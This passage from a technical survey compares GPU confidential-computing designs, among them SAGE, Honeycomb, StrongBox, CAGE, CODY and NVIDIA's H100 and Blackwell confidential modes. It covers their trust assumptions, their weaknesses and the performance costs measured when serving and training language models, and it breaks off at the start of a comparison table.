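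The program also has to be as fast as possible, because otherwise an attacker could write a faster version and use the saved time for something else. NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's native instructions, so the team decoded them from existing programs and built its own tool for writing them. The resulting program ran about 230% faster than the same code optimised by NVIDIA's assembler.

Over 100 runs, the unaltered program took 494.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The team set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 496.4 milliseconds. When they added one no-op instruction to each round, the fastest run took 496.6 milliseconds, 0.2 over the limit. About 0.5% of runs of the unaltered program also exceed the limit, in which case the enclave repeats the check.

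However, this test left out step 4. The A100 has no command to empty its cache of recently used instructions, so the program has to overflow the cache with a very long loop to make a changed instruction take effect. Waiting for instructions then left a quarter of the GPU's capacity unused. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the long loop also reduces the delay an attacker would cause, and they report no tampering test for this version. They showed a tight time limit and a defence against altered copies only in separate programs. Adding an inner loop kept the GPU fully busy again, but increased the time the enclave needed to compute the expected checksum from 47 seconds to 39 minutes.

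### From the checksum to a protected kernel

The enclave and the GPU next agree on a key with the Diffie-Hellman method, for which the GPU needs a secret random number. The enclave cannot send it a starting value for an ordinary random number generator, because the attacker can read the link, knows the program's code and could compute the same numbers. Instead, many GPU threads access the same memory location at once. Tiny differences in timing determine which bits flip, and the GPU collects the result. This yields 4 kilobytes per second, or 256 bits in about 8 milliseconds. The output passed several standard statistical tests for randomness, but these do not show that an attacker who controls the host is unable to predict or influence it.

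SAGE uses the checksum to authenticate this exchange. No attacker should know the checksum when the GPU finishes computing it, so the GPU can use it to authenticate a message that commits it to values it will reveal later. An attacker who computes the same checksum will finish after the time limit. The team verified the exchange with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, assuming that the checksum stays secret for long enough.

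The program on the GPU then computes a hash of the customer's kernel, which the enclave compares with the expected value. If they match, the program calls the kernel directly, so the host has no chance to substitute a different one. The kernel itself runs at full speed. Multiplying two 6,400 × 6,400 matrices took 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE, but the check beforehand took 757 million. The customer has to repeat the check before running another kernel, so running a language model would require combining its many kernels into one long-running program.

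The timing argument assumes that the enclave knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed, and that no faster GPU could answer instead. In the tampering test, the extra instruction slowed the program by only 0.7% on average, so an attacker who could raise the clock speed by 1% could hide it. Ivanov and colleagues suggest checking the fastest GPU in a machine first, and they expect the network delay to expose a GPU in another machine. But the check takes half a second, far longer than a message needs to cross a data centre, so a slightly faster GPU elsewhere could make up the delay. They propose tuning the number of rounds to prevent this, but fewer rounds would also shrink the delay that an extra instruction causes.

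SAGE's more basic weakness is that it trusts the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime, which both run outside the enclave, even though its attacker controls the operating system. Ivanov and colleagues leave the task of moving them into SGX to future work. The timed check also does not stop the host from reading GPU memory over MMIO while the customer's kernel runs. SAGE can give a customer evidence about the code on an unmodified GPU, but it isolates that GPU less than HIX would.

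### Proving that a kernel stays inside its memory

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) inspects each kernel before it runs. Its validator tries to prove that the kernel can never access memory outside its permitted area. The validator reads the binary code instead of the source code, so the customer doesn't have to trust the compiler. Honeycomb divides each program's addresses on the GPU into four regions, and the program's kernels may write only to the private region. A kernel's code and arguments are in a read-only region, so it can't change itself after passing inspection.

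One example in the paper is a kernel that fills an array with a number. Each thread writes one 4-byte value to base[tid], where base is the array's address and tid is the thread's number. With 128 blocks of 256 threads, tid runs from 0 to 32,767, so the kernel writes 32,768 × 4 = 131,072 bytes starting at base. The private region begins at address 0, so every write stays inside it if base is at least 131,072 bytes below the region's end.

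The validator accepts the kernel on this condition, and Honeycomb checks the actual value of base at every launch. If the private region ended at address 1,000,000, base could be at most 868,928. If an attacker tried to launch the kernel with a base of 900,000, its writes could reach 1,031,072, so Honeycomb would refuse the launch.

The validator rejects a kernel that writes to a[b[i]], which uses a number read from array b as a position in array a. The validator does not track what b contains, so it can't bound the address. If b[i] is 10 million, for example, the write lands 40 million bytes after the start of a, possibly in another region. The developer has to add a check to the kernel, such as one that skips the write when b[i] is not smaller than the length of a. The validator sometimes rejects harmless kernels in this way, but according to Mai and colleagues, any access it has proved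 safe is safe in every possible run.

Deep learning suits this method because matrix multiplication accesses memory in a regular pattern. The image-recognition network ResNet18 and the language model BERT needed no added checks. Training NanoGPT, a small language model, needed 44 checks, but the sorting kernels that contained them accounted for less than 0.02% of the running time. The validator took 162 milliseconds to inspect all of NanoGPT's kernels, a step it has to do only once.

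How much an added check slows a program depends on where it is placed. One molecular simulation ran 19% slower, mostly because of a single check inside an inner loop. When the researchers moved the check to the outer loop, the slowdown disappeared.

### Two monitors around an untrusted driver

The validator cannot stop a hostile driver from mapping one customer's GPU memory into another customer's program. Honeycomb therefore runs the customer's program in a confidential virtual machine with AMD SEV-SNP and moves the GPU driver into a separate virtual machine, the sandbox. Each contains a monitor:

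- The monitor in the customer's virtual machine has more privileges than the operating system there. It launches only kernels that have passed the inspection, checks their conditions and encrypts data on its way to the GPU.
- The monitor in the sandbox is a small hypervisor underneath Linux and the GPU driver. It intercepts the driver's MMIO traffic, records which program owns each page of GPU memory and blocks any mapping that would give a page to two programs. Graviton keeps a similar table inside a modified GPU.

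The sandbox monitor also ensures that the driver initialises the GPU correctly. Mai and colleagues found no public specification of the correct sequence for their AMD card, so they recorded one on an ordinary machine and studied the driver's source code. In the process they found five security bugs in the driver, which its developers have since fixed.

With the driver excluded, the TCB contains about 83,000 lines of code, more than half of them in the Rust runtime. The parts of Linux and its AMD driver that the researchers counted for comparison total about 1.5 million lines.

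The tests of Honeycomb used a server with two AMD EPYC 7443 processors and a Radeon RX 6900 XT, a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. BERT ran 2% slower, and NanoGPT's training time did not change. Across all 23 test programs, the results ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower. Part of this variation came from the simpler driver used in the tests, which was generally faster but copied large blocks of data more slowly. Encryption reduced the peak copying speed from 10.6 to 2.2 gigabytes per second, and launching an empty kernel took 25 microseconds instead of 13.

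Because every kernel on the GPU has passed the inspection, two programs that don't trust each other can also exchange plaintext through GPU memory. In a test with two such programs, processing one video frame this way took 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 18.6 milliseconds when the data had to pass through an encrypted buffer in main memory.

Honeycomb assumes that nothing can reach the GPU without passing the sandbox monitor. Mai and colleagues name two ways to ensure this. One is SEV-TIO, an AMD technology that extends SEV-SNP's protection to devices. The other is to boot the machine into the monitor, which then configures the IOMMU and the PCIe Access Control Services before any untrusted software runs. These settings would also block requests that a disk or network card sends directly to the GPU, a route that HIX leaves open. Without SEV-TIO or a similar technology, however, the machine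 needs tamper detection to resist physical attacks on PCIe.

The design also treats GPU memory as trusted, on the grounds that modern GPUs usually have it inside the chip's package, but the RX 6900 XT's memory chips are on the circuit board. The prototype ran the sandbox without SEV-SNP protection because passing the GPU into that virtual machine caused complications. A hostile hypervisor could therefore have altered the monitor in the sandbox, and the measurements leave out any slowdown that SEV-SNP would add. A complete version would still depend on SEV-SNP, as SAGE depends on SGX, and researchers have attacked both technologies.

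*LITE* (Yudha, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) keeps data encrypted in untrusted GPU memory and in the caches, and its kernels decrypt the data in software only after loading it into registers. AES works on blocks of 128 bits, so four neighbouring threads combine their 32-bit values, decrypt them together and take back one value each. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080, programs with regular memory access slowed by only 1.1% on average because the GPU could run other threads during decryption. Programs with irregular access slowed by 55.7%, mainly because many of their values had to be padded to fill a whole block. LITE does not run securely on a fully unmodified GPU, because the GPU has to store keys on the chip, support attestation and keep kernel code read-only. It also doesn't detect tampering with the memory chips.

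### Phones and other devices with shared memory

In most phones, the GPU is on the same chip as the processor and shares its main memory, a case that HIX excludes. A design for these devices has to control access to the memory itself, and Arm processors already have hardware for this, called TrustZone. It divides the system into a normal world, which contains the usual operating system, and a secure world. Firmware called the secure monitor controls switching between them.

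Wang, Deng and colleagues, in *Building a Lightweight Trusted Execution Environment for Arm GPUs*, describe StrongBox, which combines two existing access controls, one of which is a second stage of address translation. The operating system's page tables produce an intermediate address, and a second table, which the operating system cannot change, converts it to a physical address. Most phones leave this stage off because they don't run several virtual machines. StrongBox turns it on to block the operating system from accessing individual pages and the GPU's registers.

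The other control is the TrustZone Address Space Controller, which filters memory requests from the GPU and other devices. It can manage only eight regions, too few to protect every buffer separately, so StrongBox reserves one continuous region for protected GPU work and another for its page tables.

If the clinic ran its model on a tablet, one protected GPU task would go as follows:

1. The ordinary driver allocates the memory, loads the encrypted patient data, builds the GPU's page table and waits for other GPU tasks to finish. It then calls the secure monitor.
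2. StrongBox, which runs in the secure monitor, blocks the operating system's access to the GPU's registers and the task's memory.
3. It makes sure that no other task is hiding on the GPU, that the page table doesn't lead to unprotected memory and that nobody has changed the kernel's code.
4. It decrypts the data and starts the task.
5. When the GPU finishes, its interrupt goes to StrongBox, which encrypts the results and returns control of the GPU to the driver.

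StrongBox has to block access before it makes its checks, or the operating system could change the page table between the check and the start of the GPU task. The driver never needs the plaintext, so it can stay outside the trusted computing base. StrongBox has 1,871 lines of code, compared with about 30,000 in the driver.

The team tested it on a Juno R2, an Arm development board with a Mali-T624 GPU. Six Rodinia programs took from 4.7% (Gaussian elimination) to 15.3% (LU decomposition) longer. Only one protected program can use the GPU at a time. The threat model excludes physical attacks, and someone who tapped the memory chips during a task could read the patients' records.

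The original StrongBox, from 2022, trusted all the software in the secure world. The extended version also defends against a compromised operating system there; one widely used secure-world operating system has grown from 60,000 to 300,000 lines of code. This defence needs a feature that Arm introduced in version 8.4 of its architecture. The researchers knew of no development board with that feature, so they tested the defence on Arm's simulator and used similar operations on the Juno board to estimate its overhead, which averaged less than 0.2%.

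### Placeholder tasks for Arm's confidential architecture

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects programs in realms, which neither the ordinary operating system nor the secure world can access. The hardware checks each access to physical memory against a table that records which world the memory belongs to. Only the Monitor, the most privileged firmware, can change this table. CCA originally treated GPUs as untrusted devices, so they could not read data in a realm. Putting the GPU driver inside each realm would also add a lot of code to the realm's TCB.

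*CAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended CCA to GPUs without changing the hardware. *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) added support for FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure.

CAGE uses "shadow tasks" to let the ordinary driver schedule GPU work without access to the patients' records. The clinic keeps the records in its realm and tells the driver how large the buffers need to be. The driver prepares a stub task, which has the right structure and code but no secret data. Before the GPU starts, the Monitor blocks outside access to the GPU's registers and to the parts of the stub task it will reuse. It also checks the code and buffer descriptions against a signature from the clinic. It then creates the real task with buffers inside the clinic's realm, changes the pointers and page table to match, and submits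 it.

The Monitor uses different memory tables for the processor and the GPU. The processor's table marks the clinic's memory as part of a realm, so the operating system cannot access it. The GPU's table marks the same memory as normal, because the hardware would otherwise block the GPU. It also marks all other realms as inaccessible. When the GPU switches to another realm's task, the Monitor switches to that realm's GPU table. A malicious GPU kernel from another customer therefore cannot read the clinic's records.

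The team evaluated CAGE with Arm's emulator, which simulates CCA in software, and the Juno board, whose processors predate CCA. With CAGE, Rodinia programs took 0.58% to 5.31% longer on the GPU, but these figures are only estimates for chips with CCA. On an FPGA, which has its own memory, the overhead was 9.61% to 16.3%. The GPU version adds 1,301 lines of code. CAGE relies on CCA's support for memory encryption to protect against physical attacks on memory.

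*ACAI*, by Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, also builds on CCA, but it lets confidential virtual machines use accelerators directly. It does this by extending CCA's security rules to the accesses that a device makes. They tested it on a GPU and an FPGA.

### Recording a neural network's GPU work

Park and Lin (2021), in *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone*, avoid running the GPU's software on TrustZone's protected side. The software that applications use to control Arm's Mali GPUs is a 48-megabyte file and depends on a full operating system, which TrustZone does not provide. They build on an earlier technique called GPU replay. A developer runs the program once with the full software and records everything that passes between the processor and the GPU, including register accesses, interrupts and the memory that holds commands and kernels. Later, a 30-kilobyte program inside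 TrustZone repeats the recorded steps with new input.

Replaying a recorded run works for a neural network whose structure is fixed. An image-recognition network, for example, always receives images of the same size and runs the same layers in the same order. Its weights and buffers can stay at the same addresses, and the choice of the next kernel doesn't depend on what the image shows. Every image therefore needs the same commands, with only the numbers in the input buffer changing, so one run is enough to record every kernel the network will use. The replay program also doesn't need the parts of the GPU software that compile code or share the GPU between applications.

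A program that chooses its next kernel based on an intermediate result could take a path missing from the recording. Language models that generate text are similarly harder to record, because the number of steps varies and the KV cache grows with each token. A developer would probably have to fix a maximum length or record several versions.

A recording also works only on the exact GPU model that produced it. Even within one family, GPUs can differ in the number of cores or the format of their page tables, and the software compiles kernels to match. Park and Lin counted around 80 mobile GPU models in use, more than most developers could keep for testing. The phone itself has the right GPU, but its ordinary operating system can't be trusted to make the recording.

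To make a recording, CODY runs the GPU software on a cloud server without a GPU and sends each register access to the phone, where TrustZone passes it to the real GPU and returns the response. The cloud never receives the user's input or the model's weights, because a recording doesn't require correct results. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, sending about 2,800 accesses separately took 117 seconds over a mobile connection. To reduce this delay, CODY groups accesses, predicts the GPU's responses so that it can continue without waiting, and returns to an earlier state if a prediction was wrong. It also transfers only the commands and kernels, not the bulk of the GPU's memory.

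These changes cut the recording time for several machine-learning programs from several hundred seconds to between 10 and 40. Replaying the recordings took 25% less time than running the programs normally without protection. However, the user has to trust the cloud service, since it produces the commands that the phone replays.

### What each design requires

The table compares the six systems. In its last column, the attacker can tap memory chips but cannot open the GPU's package. Like commodity GPUs, NVIDIA's H100 leaves its memory unencrypted, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes.

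| Design | What must be trusted | What must be changed | Can a physical attacker read GPU memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Processor with SGX, GPU, enclave code, GPU driver and runtime | No hardware; needs a checksum program written for the GPU model | Difficult on the A100, whose memory is inside the package |
| Honeycomb | Processor with SEV-SNP, GPU, validator, both monitors, path to the GPU | Host software; some kernels need added checks | Yes on the card tested |
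| LITE | Processor, GPU, encryption code in the kernels | Kernels; GPUs without key storage, attestation or read-only code pages | Only in encrypted form |
| StrongBox | Arm processor, GPU, secure monitor | Firmware, GPU driver, some calls in the program | Yes, while a task runs |
| CAGE | Arm processor with CCA, GPU, Monitor | Firmware and GPU driver | Only in encrypted form if the chip encrypts main memory |
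| CODY | Arm processor, GPU, TrustZone software, cloud service | TrustZone software; GPU driver in the cloud | Yes, unless the device encrypts main memory |

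## 2022 to 2026: GPUs with protection built in

In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can check. They recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) or agree on best practices for secure hardware, including secure enclaves on commodity hardware. At the time, such enclaves existed only on CPUs, and no GPU on sale had a TEE.

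In 2022, NVIDIA announced the H100, the first GPU with a TEE. According to NAND Research (2024), the H100's confidential mode entered preview in August 2023 and became generally available in April 2024.

The H100 needs a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP to protect work. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA's driver runs inside that virtual machine, so the host can no longer load a modified driver, as Yan and colleagues did to record GPU commands. The GPU chip provides the rest of the protection.

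### Starting the GPU in a known state

Gu and colleagues worked out how the H100 enters confidential mode, partly from NVIDIA's patents and talks and partly by recording what the driver and the GPU exchange. Several small processors on the chip, separate from the cores that run GPU kernels, share the work:

1. The Foundation Security Processor starts with code that NVIDIA fixed in the chip. This code checks the signature on the processor's firmware before running it.
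2. The driver supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. It has to put this firmware in unprotected main memory, where the host could alter it, so the GPU makes its own copy and checks NVIDIA's signature on that.
3. The driver and the GPU System Processor agree on a shared secret through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and setting up keys.
4. The GPU closes most of its registers and memory to the host.
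5. A verifier program in the virtual machine requests attestation evidence from the GPU. If the evidence is correct, the customer can declare the GPU ready for use.

The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret. Of these, 32 belong to the GPU's eight logical copy engines, which move data in and out. Each engine has four keys, because user programs and the driver each use a separate key for each direction. The other 12 protect commands, error reports and the clearing of memory. As in HIX, a counter lets the receiver reject replayed messages.

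For attestation, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs the attestation evidence with it. Different firmware produces a different second key. The evidence includes 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or configuration. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then compares the GPU's hashes with the expected ones, which it gets from another NVIDIA service.

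An imitation card has no NVIDIA-certified key, so it fails this check even if a technician plugs it into a real PCIe slot. The clinic must also check the processor's attestation, because the verifier can be trusted only if the virtual machine can. Anyone who can forge the processor's evidence can therefore also undermine the GPU's.

To see how much the host can still access, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the GPU's 16-megabyte register range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, so an attacker cannot tell from the result whether a register exists at that position. Only 1,042 positions still returned a nonzero value.

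The H100 also blocks outside access to its compute protected region, which takes up most of its memory. HIX checks access in the CPU, so a disk or network card can bypass the check by sending a request directly to the GPU. The H100's firewall is in the GPU itself, so it should stop these requests too.

### What happens to a patient's record

The clinic's program and the driver run in the confidential virtual machine, whose private memory the GPU cannot read. When the program copies a record to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a bounce buffer. One of the H100's copy engines fetches the encrypted record, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into the protected region. The copy engines have encryption hardware, whereas HIX has to launch a GPU kernel to decrypt. According to NVIDIA, the driver also encrypts and signs commands and GPU kernels before they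 cross the PCIe link.

Once a GPU kernel uses the protected region, the hardware prevents it from accessing any other memory. A faulty or malicious kernel therefore can't write the record to main memory in plaintext. Results leave the GPU through a copy engine, which encrypts them for the virtual machine.

When the program frees memory, the driver sends signed commands to clear it. Another small processor, SEC2, checks the signatures and clears the memory. SEC2 can also reset the GPU, deleting the keys and wiping the memory before anything on the PCIe link can access it. HIX needs a cold boot to do this if someone kills the GPU enclave.

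### What NVIDIA has not documented

Much of this description is inference. NVIDIA's public diagrams name the small processors without explaining what each one does, and its sources are inconsistent. An NVIDIA talk assigned attestation and the switch into confidential mode to the Foundation Security Processor, while the company's patents assign both to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because customers have to trust both processors.

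The 1,042 readable positions are a bigger gap. NVIDIA doesn't publish a list of the GPU's control registers, so outsiders can't tell what these positions reveal or why the host needs them. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain.

The part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel is open source, so Gu and colleagues could add their own recording code. But the most sensitive steps, such as launching GPU kernels, are handled by the CUDA runtime and the part of the driver that runs inside programs, which are both closed source. The researchers could see which keys this closed software requests and when it calls an encryption library. From this they could only suggest how it probably protects a GPU kernel's arguments. On the paths they could examine, bulk data was encrypted, but some control information was not.

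### Does the GPU encrypt its own memory?

The H100 does not encrypt its memory. A firewall blocks the host from accessing this memory. Like Graviton, the H100 relies on the memory being inside the GPU's package to protect it from someone with physical access. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the package.

Sources conflict on whether NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the B100 adds memory encryption, and Asad and Grunseid, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe data in the B200's memory as encrypted. But Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that the B300 protects its memory with a firewall, not encryption. None of the three sources tested this directly. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security properties, while Yin and Wang cite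 Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100. In Yin and Wang's own test, confidential mode reduced the B300's memory speed by 9%, but this doesn't show whether the memory is encrypted.

NVIDIA confirms memory encryption in its release notes for one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. Its memory chips are outside the GPU's package, where an attacker could tap the connection much more easily than inside it. It remains unclear whether the B200 and B300 also encrypt their memory.

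### Several GPUs

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections, often through switches. NVIDIA's first software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to a single virtual machine. According to *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, and NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. No other customer can use these links, but someone who taps them can read the model's activations.

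Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to an answer to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* on NVIDIA's developer forum. Asad and Grunseid's measurements support this for large transfers, which slowed by 11% to 12% when the copy engines handled them and by about 18% when the GPU's cores did. For small writes from one GPU to another, the typical delay rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

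Customers can also share a Blackwell server. On a machine with eight B300s, Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions: one with all eight GPUs, two with four GPUs each, four with two each and eight with one each. They ran two confidential virtual machines at once, each with two GPUs, and each machine detected only its own pair. Data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes per second. A software bug kept Yin and Wang from running computations on the eight-GPU partition.

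The Fabric Manager, a program on the host, sets up these partitions by programming the switches. The customer's attestation evidence covers neither this program nor the switches' routing tables. In HIX, by contrast, the GPU enclave's measurement includes the routing registers. On the B300, NVLink encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, but the customer still has to rely on the host to connect the right GPUs.

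NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends the protection to 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

### Encrypting and locking the PCIe link

Two PCIe standards could make the bounce buffer unnecessary. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) lets hardware at both ends of the link encrypt PCIe packets and check them for tampering. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a device becomes part of a confidential virtual machine's protected environment:

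1. The host assigns the device to the virtual machine. A trusted component on the processor's side, such as Intel's TDX module, contacts a trusted component in the device through SPDM and verifies the device's identity and firmware.
2. The device locks its configuration, including the addresses at which it responds.
3. The virtual machine receives the evidence and decides whether to accept the device.
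4. The device can then access the virtual machine's private memory by DMA. Its packets carry a mark that identifies them as trusted, and the IOMMU limits them to the memory of that virtual machine.

In Intel's version, the TDX module manages the address translation for these accesses, so a hostile hypervisor can't redirect them as it could on an ordinary machine.

TDISP's lock serves the same purpose as HIX's MMIO lockdown. In HIX, the root complex blocks forbidden changes before they reach the device, whereas under TDISP the device itself detects them. If the host alters a locked setting, the device's interface enters an error state and stops handling the virtual machine's data. An attacker can interrupt the work this way but gains no access to it.

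HIX has to lock and trust every switch on the way to the GPU because its commands travel in plaintext. IDE can encrypt packets all the way from the root complex to the device, so a switch in between can delay or drop them but not read them. But TDISP and IDE need a device that supports them.

An NVIDIA white paper lists both bounce buffers and direct access with TDISP and IDE as ways to connect Hopper and Blackwell GPUs to a TEE. The software for direct access has taken longer. Gu and colleagues note that with NVIDIA's driver version 590, both generations still transferred data only through bounce buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026. That June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the support TDISP needs was not yet available for their B200 system.

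### Why moving data costs more than computing

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. But copying data from main memory to the GPU slowed from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. An H200, an NVIDIA GPU of the H100's generation, showed almost the same drop, from 55.3 to 10.0.

Every copy has to pass through the bounce buffer, and the processor encrypts the data in software. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core at a time does this work for each GPU. Using 16 threads instead of one reduced the speed from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang reached up to 34 gigabytes per second on the B300 by running several processes, each with its own CUDA context. This helped because the GPU's encrypted copy channels handle transfers from the same context one at a time.

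Protection also adds a fixed delay to each command, however little data it carries. On the B200, launching a kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5, about 12 more. When Asad and Grunseid ran the language model Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, a step that produced one token for each of eight requests needed about 185 separate commands. At 12 microseconds each, the delays should add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time rose by 2.3 milliseconds, from 4.5 to 6.8.

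A program can avoid most of this overhead with a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of kernels so the program can launch them with one command. In a synthetic test with about 181 kernels per step, confidential mode increased the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds when the program launched each kernel separately, but only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds when it used a graph.

Confidential mode also interferes with the common practice of copying finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU begins the next step. The program has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. On a B200 handling 64 requests at a time, this cut Qwen3-8B's throughput by 39%, from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Asad and Grunseid then moved the copying to a separate thread and made other changes to the software. In tests with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, the modified software lost between 0% and 6.5%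 of its throughput, with a median loss of 1.2% across ten combinations of input and output length.

Yin and Wang found a simpler remedy for the B300: turning off the overlapping, which is on by default. With Qwen3.6-27B and 128 requests at a time, this raised output in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, but lowered it on the unprotected GPU from 4,522 to 4,153.

### Loading and swapping models

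A service that switches between models has to send weights across the encrypted link each time. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured on the H200, copying 27 gigabytes of weights would take about 2.7 seconds with protection and half a second without, not counting the time to read and prepare the files.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* tested one H100 serving three language models of 16 to 27 gigabytes, only one of which could be loaded at a time. Requests for all three kept arriving during each 20-minute run. The GPU completed 45% to 70% more requests per second without confidential mode than with it. It answered 70% of requests within 40 seconds without confidential mode and 50% with it. In both modes, it answered more than 90% within 80 seconds.

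How the software loads a model can affect loading time more than encryption does. On a B300 in confidential mode, the standard loader in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B. At 11.3 gigabytes per second, the model's roughly 63 gigabytes of weights should load in about six seconds. Yin and Wang wrote a loader that uses several CUDA contexts in parallel and opens them in advance, and it took 8.4 seconds. They ran both loaders in confidential mode, so the difference measures the gain from better software rather than how much protection slows loading.

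The KV cache causes a similar problem when a service moves it to main memory to free GPU memory and later restores it. For a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, restoring the cache increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds in confidential mode. Turning off the overlapping reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds.

### Measured speed when serving language models

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented an H100 from Google Cloud and sent it requests at a constant rate. They report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but they divide the difference by the lower, confidential figure. Measured against normal speed, the losses are 15% and 17%. The table uses this second method throughout and gives output in tokens per second:

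| Source and hardware | Model and load | Unprotected | Confidential | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 1,459 | 1,239 | −15% |
| Same | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 994 | 820 | −17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at a time, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2,586 | 2,493 | −4% |
| Same | Same, answers of 256 tokens | 1,701 | 1,456 | −14% |
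| Yin and Wang, B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1,193 | 1,180 | −1% |
| Same | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, standard software | 5,282 | 3,981 | −25% |

The models, software and loads all differ, so readers cannot use the table to rank the GPUs. Yin and Wang's figures also come from single runs. The differences within each study are more informative. GPT-OSS-120B lost almost nothing because requests arrived so slowly that the encrypted link was idle most of the time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost a quarter of its speed because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through different parts of the network and makes many small transfers in the process.

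Throughput doesn't measure how long users wait for a response to begin. In the H100 tests, protection increased the wait for the first token by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The protected GPU also reached its maximum throughput with fewer requests in progress. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that maximum was 0.84 requests per second with 32 in progress, compared with 1.01 with 40 in progress on the unprotected GPU.

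*Confidential LLM Inference* found a smaller loss on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where Llama2 7B ran 4.4% to 7.5% slower. The loss shrank with larger batches or longer inputs. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead for Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that such low overhead is achievable only with suitable software and settings.

### When GPUs have to exchange data

Encrypting NVLink traffic adds overhead that better host software cannot remove. In the MiniMax-M2.7 tests, each layer was split across the GPUs, which had to combine their results after every layer. The GPUs exchange much more data when reading a long prompt than when generating one token. Short answers lost more speed in the table because they had less generated text to offset the overhead of reading the prompt. With answers of 2,048 tokens, using four GPUs instead of eight cut the loss from about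 3% to 1.5% and still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU speed.

The way a model is divided across GPUs also affects the loss on long inputs. When Asad and Grunseid split MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers across GPUs, the loss grew from 9% with inputs of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. With another model, Qwen3.5-397B, they kept each request's attention on a single GPU, and the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

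Training requires even more data exchange. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a common method in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and trains on different data. After each batch, the GPUs combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes. They do this by passing pieces of the gradients around a ring, and each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. With n GPUs, one complete exchange takes 4(n − 1) encryptions and decryptions per GPU, or 12 with four GPUs. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needs 142 such exchanges per batch, so each of four GPUs performs 1,704 encryptions and decryptions.

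On four GPUs, training took 8.7 times as long on average with protection, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to about threefold. Lee and colleagues measured these times using their own encryption programs on the GPUs' cores, because NVIDIA had not yet released software for this kind of protected training. On a single H100, training times with their method and NVIDIA's differed by up to 16%, but a test with one GPU can't measure how fast dedicated hardware encrypts traffic between GPUs.

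Asad and Grunseid trained on eight B200s that have this hardware. A training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, a slowdown of 13%. The slowdown was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, and 24% for a version of the first model that used lower-precision numbers, which speed up the calculations themselves. The two studies can't show exactly how much the hardware helps, because these models are much larger than GPT-2 XL and were divided among the GPUs differently. But they do show that Lee and colleagues' results are a poor guide to training on Blackwell.

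### HIX and confidential GPUs compared

| | HIX | NVIDIA's confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|
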